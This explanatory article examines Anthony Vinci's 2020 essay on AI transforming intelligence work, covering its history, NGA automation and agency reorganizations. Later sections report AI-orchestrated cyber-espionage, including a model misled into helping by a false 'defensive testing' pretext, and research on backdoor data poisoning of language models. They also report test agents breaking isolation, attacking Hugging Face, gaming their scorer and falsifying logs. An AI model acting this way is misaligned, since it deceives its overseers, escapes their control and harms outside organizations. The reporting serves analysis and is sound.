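# Anthony Vinci's essay "The Coming Revolution in Intelligence Affairs"

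## The author, the essay and the history of its central idea

*The Coming Revolution in Intelligence Affairs* is an essay by Anthony Vinci, a former chief technology officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that makes maps and analyzes satellite and other imagery. The American magazine *Foreign Affairs* published it on August 31, 2020. Vinci predicts that artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems, which are machines such as drones or software agents that act without a person directing each step, will do most intelligence work. Machines will collect and analyze secrets and use the results to make decisions, and other machines will spy on them. Vinci calls this shift a "revolution in intelligence affairs" (RIA). He thinks that technological progress and competition have already started it and that nobody can stop it, so US agencies must prepare or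 risk losing their advantage.

Vinci expects people to remain part of intelligence. In his account, the machines will ultimately still study human politics, societies, economies and armies, and the work will still be stealing and protecting secrets. But he expects the machines to work at a speed and scale that human officers cannot match.

### How intelligence work is organized

In 2005, RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published *Toward a Revolution in Intelligence Affairs*, a report by Deborah Barger, a career US intelligence officer. The report starts from the broad definition of intelligence in US law. That definition includes counterintelligence, the work of protecting a country against foreign spies, as well as information about what foreign governments, organizations and people can do, intend to do and are doing.

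Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle. In *A Revolution in Intelligence Affairs?*, Gregory Treverton writes that it begins with requirements and moves on to collection. He once chaired the National Intelligence Council, which writes the US government's long-range assessments. Suppose the White House wants to know whether a hostile state is about to test a missile. That question becomes a requirement. Agencies then collect information by photographing the launch site from orbit, intercepting the engineers' calls or questioning a recruited official. Analysts compare the results, judge how much to believe and write an assessment, which a briefer takes to the decision-maker. The answer usually raises another question, and the cycle starts again.

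The United States divides much of this labor by type of source. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs human sources and employs analysts who use every kind of material. The National Security Agency handles signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. NGA handles geospatial intelligence, which comes from imagery and location data, and the National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates the spy satellites. These agencies, along with the intelligence arms of the military services and several civilian departments, make up the intelligence community, which had 17 members in 2019. This division builds expertise but also separates the agencies from one another. Barger complains that they develop new technology in separate "stovepipes" and sometimes pay for the same thing twice.

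The jobs of case officer and analyst both matter for Vinci's story. A case officer recruits and runs human sources, usually abroad, and the job depends on judging and persuading people. An analyst works out what reports, intercepts or images mean, and may never meet a source. The person who receives the intelligence is called the "consumer". A 1994 CIA guide, which Barger follows, defines the consumer as an authorized person who uses intelligence to make decisions or to produce more intelligence, so a machine could not be a consumer under that definition.

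### Official, founder, investor

Vinci started his career as a case officer. He told Deborah Kalb (2025), in *Q&A with Anthony Vinci*, that he took the job in his twenties and went to Iraq. *NGA appoints new director of plans and programs*, Intelligence Community News' notice of his later hiring at NGA, describes him less specifically as a Defense Department "staff officer" in Iraq, Africa, Asia and the Middle East. After this early work, he left government for business and founded Findyr, which gathered data by crowdsourcing.

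His return began in November 2016, when he met NGA's director, Robert Cardillo, and its deputy director, Sue Gordon, in New York to discuss using the agency's data as a currency in deals with companies, according to Trajectory Magazine's *NGA Offers Data for Partnerships* (2017). He joined on January 30, 2017 as director of plans and programs, and later became associate director for capabilities, in charge of the offices for technology, research, contracting and finance. In February 2018 the agency made him its first chief technology officer, the title readers of the essay know him by, and he left for the private sector on July 7, NGA (2018) announced. C4ISRNET's *NGA's first chief technology officer steps down* (2018) put his tenure in that post at about five months, out of some seventeen at the agency.

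Vinci had already made part of the essay's argument by 2018. He told Mark Pomerleau (2018), in *Here's how one agency is redefining the role of CTO*, that NGA had to automate because people alone could not take in and analyze all the information available. His argument then was about workload, and it treated machines as an aid to an agency that still served human readers.

He went into finance after NGA. George Mason University's *Anthony Vinci*, a profile from about the time of the essay, lists him as a managing director of Tracker Capital Management and, before that, an executive at Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund. Tracker is a venture capital firm that invests mainly in emerging technologies. Vinci was also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and sat on the boards of technology companies or advised them.

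Vinci wrote as both a former official and an investor. As an official, he had tried to bring AI into a working intelligence agency, which few people who write on the subject have done. As an investor, he worked for a firm that put money into new technology, and in the essay he tells the government that it cannot do without new technology. This background is a reason to ask for evidence where he asserts that the change is inevitable, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Finance may also have shaped how he thinks. When he explained his case to Kalb in 2025, he compared spy agencies to hedge funds, which had to follow or fall behind once some of their rivals began to trade on machine analysis in the 1980s. The comparison helps explain competitive pressure but is weaker on results, because a fund learns quickly whether a trade made money, while an agency may wait years to find out whether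 an assessment was right, and sometimes never does.

Vinci also discussed the thesis publicly with Cardillo at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Cardillo was a distinguished fellow. CSET presented the topic in Vinci's terms, with machines as consumers of intelligence, decision-makers and targets. Cardillo was a sympathetic colleague who had brought Vinci into NGA and promoted him there.

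### From military affairs to intelligence affairs

Vinci adapted the term "revolution in intelligence affairs" from an older debate over the "revolution in military affairs", the idea that new technology, together with new organization and doctrine, can transform how wars are fought. Barger traces this idea to Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, head of the Soviet General Staff, who wrote in the 1970s of a "military technical revolution". Ogarkov saw American advances such as long-range strike as signs of a sudden break in the history of war, and feared they would let the United States win a conventional war in Europe.

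Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, took up the question and reached a different answer. He looked for cases in history where a new technology had given one side a lopsided advantage, and concluded that technology alone had never done so. The winners had rebuilt their operations and organizations around it. The American version of the phrase therefore dropped the word "technical". Such rebuilding can be slow. In the late 1970s, General Donn Starry of the US Army worked out how to use new long-range weapons against the second wave of a Soviet attack before it reached the front. He told Barger that the concept paper took him eight years and the doctrine another year. He estimated that he gave the briefing a thousand times.

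The political scientist Richard Harknett questioned the idea in 2000, asking why the United States should overturn a system it already dominated. He thought step-by-step adaptation was safer. Even a study friendly to the idea, by Richard Hundley of RAND in 1999, found that as many of these revolutions fail as succeed. It also found that dominant powers rarely start them, and that the country that invents a technology is often not the first to exploit it fully. The last finding fits Vinci's warning to Washington, but the failure rate weighs against his claim that the outcome is settled. Vinci himself uses "revolution in military affairs" to mean the rise of AI and autonomous weapons, which is narrower than Marshall's meaning and puts technology back at the center.

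By early 2003 people in intelligence were applying the phrase to their own field. RAND held a workshop titled "A Revolution in Intelligence Affairs" that January. William Nolte's *Keeping Pace with the Revolution in Military Affairs*, published in the CIA's own journal in late summer, called for such a revolution. Nolte was a senior official responsible for analysis across the agencies, and he had just watched the invasion of Iraq. The military's conduct impressed him more than its equipment. His best example is an air commander who learned that Iraqi air defenses were weak and that his attack planes could not stay long enough over their targets. The commander moved the unarmed tanker aircraft forward, against the rules set before the war, while superiors who could have interfered stayed on the line and let him. Nolte argued that if intelligence agencies could not learn to behave like that,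 the Pentagon would leave them behind. He wrote that technology would be the basis of the revolution, but the revolution itself "will be in behavior".

Barger did her research between September 2002 and August 2003, after the September 11 attacks, and gave the phrase its fullest early treatment. Treverton later called her report "seminal". She counted more than 20 official commissions and boards that had tried to reform US intelligence since 1947, few of which had changed much. She thought reform failed because each panel fixed the last mistake and so prepared the agencies for a repeat of it. The agencies' founders wanted them to warn that an enemy state might attack, but after 2001 the public also expected them to identify which individual would attack, where and on what day.

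She wanted the agencies to have a permanent capacity to change. Her version of an RIA has a cultural part, in which staff question established practice and leaders invite criticism, and a procedural part, in which the agencies write a formal doctrine, build a coalition of advocates, run experiments and measure the results. Reorganization comes last, if at all, because nobody can design the right structure before deciding what the agencies are for. Congress took the opposite approach in December 2004, shortly before her report came out, when it created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies.

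Barger says little about machines. She declined to discuss particular technologies because she thought an unclassified report was no place for it. Her main example of a technical change, the rapid sharing of information between agencies, is really about habits, because the means to share already existed and policies and attitudes stood in the way. She uses "revolution in intelligence affairs" to mean a way for an institution to keep adapting to whatever comes, while Vinci uses it to mean one particular change that he says is coming.

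### What Vinci adds

The nearest forerunner in subject is "Spies, Lies, and Algorithms" by Amy Zegart, an intelligence scholar and fellow at the Hoover Institution, and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. *Foreign Affairs* published it in 2019, a year before Vinci's essay. It opens with an account of how US agencies knew that Russia used social media for propaganda at home and in Ukraine, yet took at least two years to see that it was doing the same to Americans before the 2016 election. The operation reached more than 120 million US citizens.

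Zegart and Morell treat this as a preview. Cheap satellites, phones and search engines now give weak states and individuals information that only a superpower could once collect. By some estimates the world's stored data doubles every two years, and policymakers can read much of it before any analyst has checked it, which pushes analysts to work faster and in less depth. Zegart and Morell write that AI can improve analysis but can also produce forged video that analysts may be unable to expose. They ask for a congressional commission, a separate agency for open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public material) and easier movement of technologists in and out of government. Barger wanted to leave measures like a new agency until last.

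The texts suggest that Vinci was the first to see machines as users of intelligence and not only as tools for humans, but Zegart and Morell had already described machines as targets. They write that offensive cyber-operations target machines or systems that change within seconds. Because a routine patch can make a cyberweapon useless, an attack depends on constantly updated intelligence about the machine. They also describe a contest in which one algorithm produces forgeries and another tries to detect them. Machines were targets even earlier, since signals intelligence has long included the emissions of radars and missiles.

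Vinci has a different kind of machine in mind. He writes that machines will spy on other machines to learn what those machines "are doing or are planning to do". Unlike a radar, a drone or software agent that chooses its own next step may have something like plans, and an adversary then has a reason to study how it chooses.

Vinci's claim about the users of intelligence is newer. In Zegart and Morell's essay, everyone who receives intelligence is a person, usually a policymaker short of time, and Barger's consumers are people too. The closest thing to an exception is Nolte's remark about the guided bombs of the Iraq war, which needed accurate and timely information and, on the evidence, received it. But people chose those bombs' targets. In Vinci's forecast, machines take in the intelligence and make the decision themselves, and the earlier writers offer hardly any precedent for this.

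## How machines become collectors, users and targets of intelligence

Vinci predicts a series of steps, each leading to the next. Sensors collect more data than people can read, so agencies use software to read it, and rivals must then automate too or fall behind. Drones and software agents come to carry out many operations. They need information faster than human briefers can supply it, so machines become the main users of intelligence as well as its collectors and analysts. Machines that make decisions are then worth spying on and deceiving, and eventually spying and counter-spying continue in a loop without people. By late 2026, there is plenty of evidence for the early steps but much less for the later ones.

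### The flood of data

Vinci bases his data premise on a prediction he attributes to NGA, that data would increase a millionfold within five years. The figure appears to come from a speech that Cardillo, then the agency's director, gave on June 5, 2017. According to the text NGA (2017) published, Cardillo said only that in five years "there may be a million times more" geospatial data. Treverton later repeated the figure, citing Vinci's essay, but wrote that the data "will" increase a million times.

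A millionfold increase in five years is about a 16-fold increase each year, or a doubling every three months. Zegart and Morell put the doubling time for all the world's stored data at two years, which gives less than a sixfold increase over five years.

NGA's own holdings did not grow at anywhere near Cardillo's rate. Whitworth, then the agency's director, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025) that it stored more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud. A millionth of that is 290 gigabytes. Yet NGA took in more than 12 million images in a single year, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Destination* (2018). If those images had to fit in 290 gigabytes, each would get about 24 kilobytes, enough for a thumbnail. The agency may have data outside that cloud account, but even if the true total were a hundred times larger, each image would get only 2.4 megabytes,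 about the size of a phone snapshot.

Cardillo also said in his speech that one sensor in one combat theater already produced the equivalent of three seasons of professional American football in high definition every day. That is about 2,300 hours of video, or several terabytes, enough to fill the laptop many times over.

NGA's holdings are not a measure of how much geospatial data exists in the world. Phones, cars and commercial satellites record locations that no intelligence agency stores, and the size of NGA's holdings depends on what it chose to keep and how well it compressed the files. It can also buy commercial data that it does not yet hold. Cardillo gave no starting figure for the world's total, so his forecast is hard to test as a claim about all geospatial data. NGA now plans for far slower growth. Its present director, Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress in April that the volume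 of data the agency takes in would more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Tripling in six years means growing about 20 percent a year, whereas at the pace of the 2017 forecast it would take less than five months.

Vinci's argument depends only on there being more data than people can read, which there is, and not on the millionfold figure. Cardillo estimated that reading by hand all the commercial satellite imagery expected over the next 20 years would take eight million analysts. Markham (2026), NGA's deputy director, told a House subcommittee in March that the agency has just over 15,000 people in all jobs. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) reports that it has added more than 200 satellites in two years. Treverton worries that important facts will go unnoticed in all this material, as reports of Arab men interested in flying lessons did before September 11, and he expects AI to help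 prevent such lapses.

### What the agencies have automated

Automation was under way well before the essay. In the 2017 speech, Cardillo set a goal of automating 75 percent of his analysts' tasks so that they could concentrate on the hardest 25 percent. His example was a program called Beachfront, which had traced the coastline of a river delta on the border of India and Bangladesh in under six minutes, a task that would have taken an analyst five hours.

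A year later Cardillo reported that algorithms had produced 75 percent of the 50 million observations NGA had indexed. That percentage matches his goal, but a count of observations is a poor measure of labor, because a program may log a thousand parked trucks while an analyst studies one missile site. Markham gave a closer measure in March 2026, when he said that automated tools did about 30 percent of "basic analytic work", which is well short of the goal after almost nine years.

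The agency's best-known tool is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to have software make a first pass through surveillance data. NGA's version detects objects in imagery. In May 2025, Whitworth said it had 20,000 active users, more than twice as many as in January, and ten months later Markham said it had over 30,000. Markham also said Maven had cut the time needed to find an object by as much as 80 percent "in some cases".

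Whitworth's most dramatic example was a targeting cell at Fort Bragg, where 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war cell, which had more than 2,000. He did not say how performance was measured. Other military equipment also improved in the two decades between the cells, so Maven may not be the only reason the newer one needed fewer people.

NGA needed 7,500 new maps to cover Latin America. Whitworth said the whole job would have taken seven and a half years by the old process and took about seven and a half weeks by the new one, which makes it about fifty times faster. The time to make a single map fell by a factor of more than 4,000, from about two months to 20 minutes, but the agency used to work on many maps at once. Most of NGA's published figures measure speed, and few measure accuracy. One exception is Whitworth's statement that a system for sorting maritime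 safety messages reduced data entry errors by 35 percent.

In June 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA had begun circulating products labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes him describing the label as a notice that "what you are looking at has not been touched by human hands". The label also shows which steps a machine performed, for example whether it interpreted the image or only sent out the result. Whitworth wanted readers, including commanders and the president, to know this so that they could ask questions. He added that for targeting, warning and safe navigation, a person may still need to double-check the model.

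In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as written with no human involvement. Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They will draft key judgments and check drafts against the agency's standards, but they "won't do the thinking for our analysts", he said in the speech covered by Defense One (2026). He wants officers to manage teams of AI tools within a decade.

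NGA's leaders set a similar limit on machines. Bredenkamp wants NGA to become an "AI first organization", but with people in the loop on the most important decisions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). At both agencies, then, machines now do some of the work of analysts, but the customers for intelligence are still people.

### Machines as customers

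Vinci's claim that machines will become customers of intelligence depends on machines that act. He told Kalb in 2025 that the US military would soon fight mainly with drones and other autonomous systems, and that people then "truly won't be able to keep up". Targeting already shows this pressure. Whitworth said that Army leaders want units to make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. In a cell of 20, each person would have 72 seconds per target. That person is still the customer, but has little time to do more than accept or reject what the software shows.

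Hacking offers clearer cases because a program can collect information and act on it in the same place. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of an operation it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers got Anthropic's model Claude to take part by falsely presenting the work as defensive security testing. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, in which the hackers tried to break into about 30 organizations.

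A larger case followed in October 2026. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that a Chinese-linked espionage group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used AI agents against more than 200 organizations in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries and American defense companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders then operated inside nine of the organizations.

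The division of labor in that campaign resembles the intelligence cycle. A person chose the targets and set the goals, which correspond to the cycle's requirements. A main agent passed work to planning agents and worker agents, which recorded what they learned in a shared store and used it to pick the next step. The operator supplied an old file of authentication keys for the attack on a Greek government body. An agent used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes, then found settings in a user's sent mail that helped it reach the internal network. The agent could use the mailboxes without waiting for an analyst to write them up. The operator still gave instructions, in Chinese, at decision points.

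Google's security researchers described an attack with even less supervision. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the system compared widely used software before and after each security fix, inferred which weakness the fix had closed, and wrote and launched an attack on machines that still had the weakness. The system therefore both produced the intelligence and used it. The attack is poor evidence about what spy agencies do, because the known targets were French media, entertainment and education websites and Google did not link it to a state. Google also saw a Chinese-linked group building an automated framework, probably for espionage.

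The FBI warned on December 5, 2026 that attackers were using such tools against governments and critical infrastructure around the world. In the campaigns covered by The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), people still picked the targets and oversaw the runs. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found that the tools use known techniques against known weaknesses, but work faster and on more organizations at once. This evidence supports Vinci on speed and scale more than it supports the idea that machines have become the main customers for intelligence.

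### Deceiving a machine

If a machine's judgment can lead a country to deploy its armies, an adversary will want to know how the machine reaches that judgment. Vinci imagines an AI system that monitors another country to judge whether war is coming. That country's own AI system feeds it false data. The first system detects the deception but behaves as though it has not.

Each move requires intelligence about a machine. B must learn which sources A uses and how much weight it gives them in order to choose convincing false data. A can detect the deception only if it has at least one source that B does not control. Pretending to be fooled is harder, because A's side must appear to act on the false data while secretly preparing for the real situation, and any visible precaution may reveal the pretence. B then has to find out whether A really accepted the data, and the process repeats. Human intelligence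 services have long deceived each other in this way. In the Second World War, the British turned captured German agents and used them to send false reports to Berlin. The machines Vinci describes would do this faster, perhaps too fast for their owners to know which side was being fooled.

A can lose even when it is not fooled. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A puts the chance of war at 5 percent and then detects troop trains heading for the border. It expects to see such trains 80 percent of the time before a war and 8 percent of the time otherwise. If A trusts the data, its estimate rises to about 34 percent. If A instead allows a 30 percent chance that B would fake the trains whether or not war was coming, the estimate rises only to about 11 percent, so B can weaken a real warning just by making A suspect a fake.

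In this scenario, B deceives a system through its inputs without altering it. In data poisoning, an adversary corrupts the data a model learns from, so that the finished model makes mistakes even when its inputs are accurate. Cardillo raised both concerns in 2017, when he said that NGA had to protect the integrity of its algorithms as well as its pixels and data.

Poisoning a language model takes less material than researchers had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with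 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

The result falls some way short of Vinci's scenario. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the experiments did not test anything as subtle as a model underrating the risk of war. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Intelligence agencies are still exposed. Whitworth said that NGA had started to train "the best industry models" on its own reports, and companies generally build such models from text on the public web, where an adversary can also publish.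 An adversary could also combine the two methods by planting a trigger in training and later slipping it into the working system's inputs. Vinci proposes that US agencies take covert action against rival AI in turn.

### The comparison with trading

Vinci likens machine intelligence to high-speed trading, in which computers buy and sell against one another faster than people can follow. The comparison has the same weakness as his later one with hedge funds, because the result of each trade is known almost at once, so a trading program's owners can correct it over thousands of trades a day.

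A system that judges an adversary's intent gets few such corrections. Wars are rare, so it may face only a few real tests in a decade. Even a correct warning can be hard to confirm, because if the threatened country mobilizes and no attack comes, nobody can be sure whether the warning was wrong or the mobilization prevented the attack. The geospatial intelligence conference DGI has published the related point that developers train AI on labeled data they assume to be true, whereas intelligence, as the scholar Mark Lowenthal puts it, seeks only the best approximation of reality.

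This difference fits the record of automation so far, in which the greatest gains have come where someone can check the answer soon. People can check a coastline against the image, and a break-in succeeds or fails within hours. Hacking is much closer to trading in this respect than strategic warning is. An exchange can also halt trading when programs go wrong, but two rival intelligence services have no equivalent authority over them.

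When a machine's conclusion can't be scored quickly, people have to judge it by its reasoning. Treverton therefore argues that the whole enterprise depends on algorithms transparent enough, and analysts good enough, to make sense of the results. Otherwise, analysts will doubt the results and fail to persuade policymakers, who are even more skeptical. NGA's label only partly meets this condition, because it shows which steps a machine performed but not why the machine reached its answer. Treverton also assumes a human analyst and a human reader. If the intelligence goes to a drone instead, nobody has to be persuaded before the drone acts, so any scrutiny must come earlier, when people decide whether to trust the system at all. NGA has begun this kind of scrutiny with a program to accredit models, which had approved two by May 2025.

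### Whether the machines do as intended

Vinci's main concern is that the United States will lose to its rivals. He does not ask whether an agency's own machines will do what the agency intends. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why that question matters.

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking exercises and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Many of the agents had been given exercises that were accidentally impossible to solve. They looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer instead, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently mainly to learn how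 the scorer worked. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was outside their assignment.

The agents were, in effect, spying on a machine to deceive it, much as in Vinci's scenario, but nobody had asked them to and the machine belonged to their own side. They also acted on bad intelligence. They had already worked out how to produce the codes needed to pass, but they expected the scorer to read their activity records and reject any code obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI had not set up.

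Some agents learned to falsify the records, so that a log showed one command while the agent ran another. METR found this in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale, and in the reasoning it saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. It cautioned that its investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. These were experimental systems on a hacking test, and an intelligence agency might control its own more tightly. But software that an agency sends to break into foreign networks would use similar skills, and the agency would rely on similar logs to learn what the software had done.

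## What the essay asks intelligence agencies to change

Vinci's recommendations are short and general. He wants US agencies to spend heavily on AI, reconsider how they divide their work, learn more about technology and the economy, covertly slow rivals' AI, protect their own AI, and change their culture. The government has since taken steps that resemble several of these proposals, but officials did not credit the essay in their announcements, and NGA had made some of the changes before he wrote it.

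### Money, automation and culture

Vinci asks for large investments in AI and in channels that send intelligence straight to machines. He wants the channels because he expects machines to become the main customers for intelligence. A drone needs coordinates, labels and probabilities in a format its software accepts, rather than a written assessment, and it needs them faster than someone can copy them from one classified network to another.

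NGA has built part of such a channel. Its software now passes findings to other software, but a person still views the final results. Whitworth said in 2025 that Maven reached its users through more than 35 other military software tools, on networks at three levels of security. Another NGA system, GAMBLER, runs detection models close to the troops and sends the results to their handheld devices.

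Vinci also wants offices dedicated to automation. One argument for a separate office is that analysts who do a task by hand have little reason to design their own replacement. NGA had a post dedicated to automation three years before the essay. According to a speech NGA published, Cardillo named Buzz Roberts director of artificial intelligence, automation and augmentation in June 2017 and told him to start with surveillance video. NGA later announced that it had made Mark Munsell its chief AI officer, to list its AI projects, recommend new ones and set rules for their use. He remained head of the data directorate.

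In *NGA Unveils Its Own Rapid Capabilities Office*, Machi reports that the agency set up this office in October 2025 because its leaders thought it needed a faster way to adopt new technology. A wider internal reorganization took effect at the same time. The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) attributes the reorganization to a Defense Department review and to the creation of program executive offices, which manage major purchases.

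Culture is hard to change by announcement. At a panel in late 2025, Cardillo called imagery analysis a "guild" and said he had worried that its pride in past work would stop it from questioning its methods. He brought in Vinci to disturb it. Staff pictured Vinci "with this dark cloak and this scythe", coming to eliminate the humans, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *New Frontiers in Intelligence*. Cardillo tried to reassure them that machines would answer what, where and when, while people would answer why and what comes next. He now credits Vinci with changing the whole intelligence community, but he hired Vinci and offered no measure of the change.

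### Whether to keep the agencies separate

The essay calls for a review of two old divisions, between signals and geospatial intelligence and between civilian and military intelligence. Separate agencies suit people, who may need years to learn to read radar emissions or satellite images, but a program can search both kinds of data at once if it has access to them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, likewise warns in *The Intelligence Edge* that AI could make organization by type of source "irrelevant or ill-suited to future missions". CSIS's follow-up, *The Collection Edge*, adds that the boundaries between human spying, signals intelligence and hacking are blurring as secrets become digital.

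A merger would put specialist skills at risk. NGA itself came from a 1996 merger of the Defense Department's mapmakers with imagery analysts from the CIA and elsewhere, and its staff still practice two separate crafts. Some sort safety messages for ships, while others look for military targets. An agency that also intercepted communications would have to train and promote people in a third craft, and its leaders would probably know only one of the three well.

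A Pentagon nominee named Berkowitz said he was open to a different merger, of the Space Force with the National Reconnaissance Office. But he warned that any major change could be disruptive and said the department should "first do no harm", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Nominee on Consolidating Space Force and NRO*.

The law also treats the agencies' data differently. The government generally needs a court order to target an American's communications, but it doesn't need one for each satellite image. A combined database would have to enforce both sets of rules, and a model trained on all of it might mix material that the law keeps apart. The National Security Agency and NGA both belong to the Defense Department, so joining them would not combine civilian and military intelligence. Merging civilian and military agencies would be a bigger step. The National Security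 Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and any role in internal security. Covert action requires the president's written approval and notice to Congress, but the law exempts "traditional military activities". A merged service might be tempted to label an operation as whichever of the two brought less scrutiny.

Agencies could get much of the benefit without merging. CSIS found that data labels differ between agencies, and sometimes within one, so analysts do much of the sorting that AI could do. Common labels would help AI take on more of that work. Staff from different agencies can also work in the same room. At NGA's headquarters, members of the Space Force help direct satellites in a joint center that checks whether the government is about to pay for the same image or analysis twice.

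The government has reorganized since the essay appeared, but for reasons other than Vinci's. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced cuts to her office (ODNI). She moved the core work of its centers on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats into other units. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* cites duplication and political bias as the reasons, not changes in technology. It promises to shrink the office by nearly 50 percent. But Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports a drop from nearly 2,000 employees in February to about 1,300 after the reorganization, a cut of about 35 percent.

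Vinci advises intelligence agencies to prepare early for a distant change. Two of Gabbard's decisions go against the spirit of that advice. She closed the group that wrote long-range forecasts, accusing it of pushing a partisan agenda, and told the intelligence community's advanced research agency to work on near-term problems.

The office has had little stability since then. Gabbard's temporary successor, Bill Pulte, announced another cut in July 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). Jay Clayton took over in August and has undone several of his predecessors' projects. He wants to return the office to its traditional job of coordinating the 18 agencies, according to Palmer (2026), *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*. More broadly, critics in Myre (2026), *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*,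 accuse President Trump of dismantling much of what the government built after September 11.

In October 2026 Trump also put Clayton in charge of a White House "Super Intelligence Force". According to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026), its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) lists consumers, religious organizations and AI companies among the groups it will consult. It is therefore a general AI policy body, with no evident mandate to redesign intelligence work.

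### Economic intelligence and a center to run it

Vinci wants new or larger offices to study technology, supply chains and venture capital. A rival's progress in AI depends on chips, researchers and investors, which agencies set up to count missiles may not follow closely. He gave an example in an earlier article, *Competitive Climate* (The National Interest, February 2020). If a promising American startup takes Chinese venture capital, it may become unable to get security clearances or government contracts in some fields, which lets China deprive the US military of a technology without stealing it.

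The article is much more specific than the essay. Vinci wrote that US knowledge of the world economy was not "in the same league as some relatively tiny hedge funds". He wanted agencies to hire hundreds of economic intelligence officers and to accept economic espionage as part of their job, with the expertise based mainly at the CIA. He also proposed a National Economic Defense Center.

Vinci modeled the proposed center on the National Counterterrorism Center, which the government created after September 11 to bring together information held by separate agencies. The new center would do the same for economic threats. Its staff would watch the world economy in something like a real-time operations room, compare what each department knew, coordinate the response and give the president one person responsible for policy options. For example, it could help officials decide whether to block a foreign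 purchase of an American company, or it could supply evidence for a prosecution over stolen technology.

ODNI and the Treasury would run the center jointly. Vinci wanted its staff to come from the intelligence agencies, the military, law enforcement, the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, and the regulators of aviation and the stock market. Experts from private companies would work alongside officials, which he called the most revolutionary part.

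Vinci would give this center more power than the counterterrorism center it is modeled on. He wrote that it would be "directing responses to threats", but the law forbids the head of the counterterrorism center to direct the execution of operations. Economic responses would be even harder to command from one place, because tariffs, sanctions and criminal charges each fall under a different authority. The company experts would know the markets well, but they might also see secrets that could help their employers or hurt a competitor, and Vinci did not explain how the center would prevent that.

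The *Foreign Affairs* essay reduces this design to the general call for offices that study technology and business. The CIA took a step in that direction in October 2021, when its director, William Burns, created a Transnational and Technology Mission Center to cover new technologies, economic security, climate change and global health. He also created a center on China, the post of chief technology officer and a fellowship that brings in outside experts for one or two years. According to CIA (2021), the changes came from reviews that Burns had begun that spring.

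The need Vinci described has wide support. At his confirmation hearing, Clayton called national security and economic security "synonymous" and said that understanding economic consequences was "an essential part of intelligence", according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026). Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, would be a natural sponsor for the center. But ODNI, which Vinci wanted as one of the center's two parent organizations, has lost much of its staff, and Vinci was still proposing the center in his 2025 book.

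### Protecting AI and attacking it

Vinci wants counterintelligence officers with technical and economic expertise. A foreign service could target an American AI system without recruiting an official, by corrupting the training data, compromising a chip supplier or buying a share of the company that builds the model. An officer trained to catch human traitors might not recognize these methods as espionage.

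The National Security Agency has acted on the technical part. Its director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center on September 28, 2023, to oversee the adoption of AI in national security systems and develop ways to evaluate AI and its risks, according to Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. NSA says the center aims to defend the nation's AI by using intelligence about adversaries and working with companies and universities. Economic expertise has had less attention. In its 2025 plans for the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, ODNI listed security clearances, foreign intelligence threats and leaks, but neither AI nor investment.

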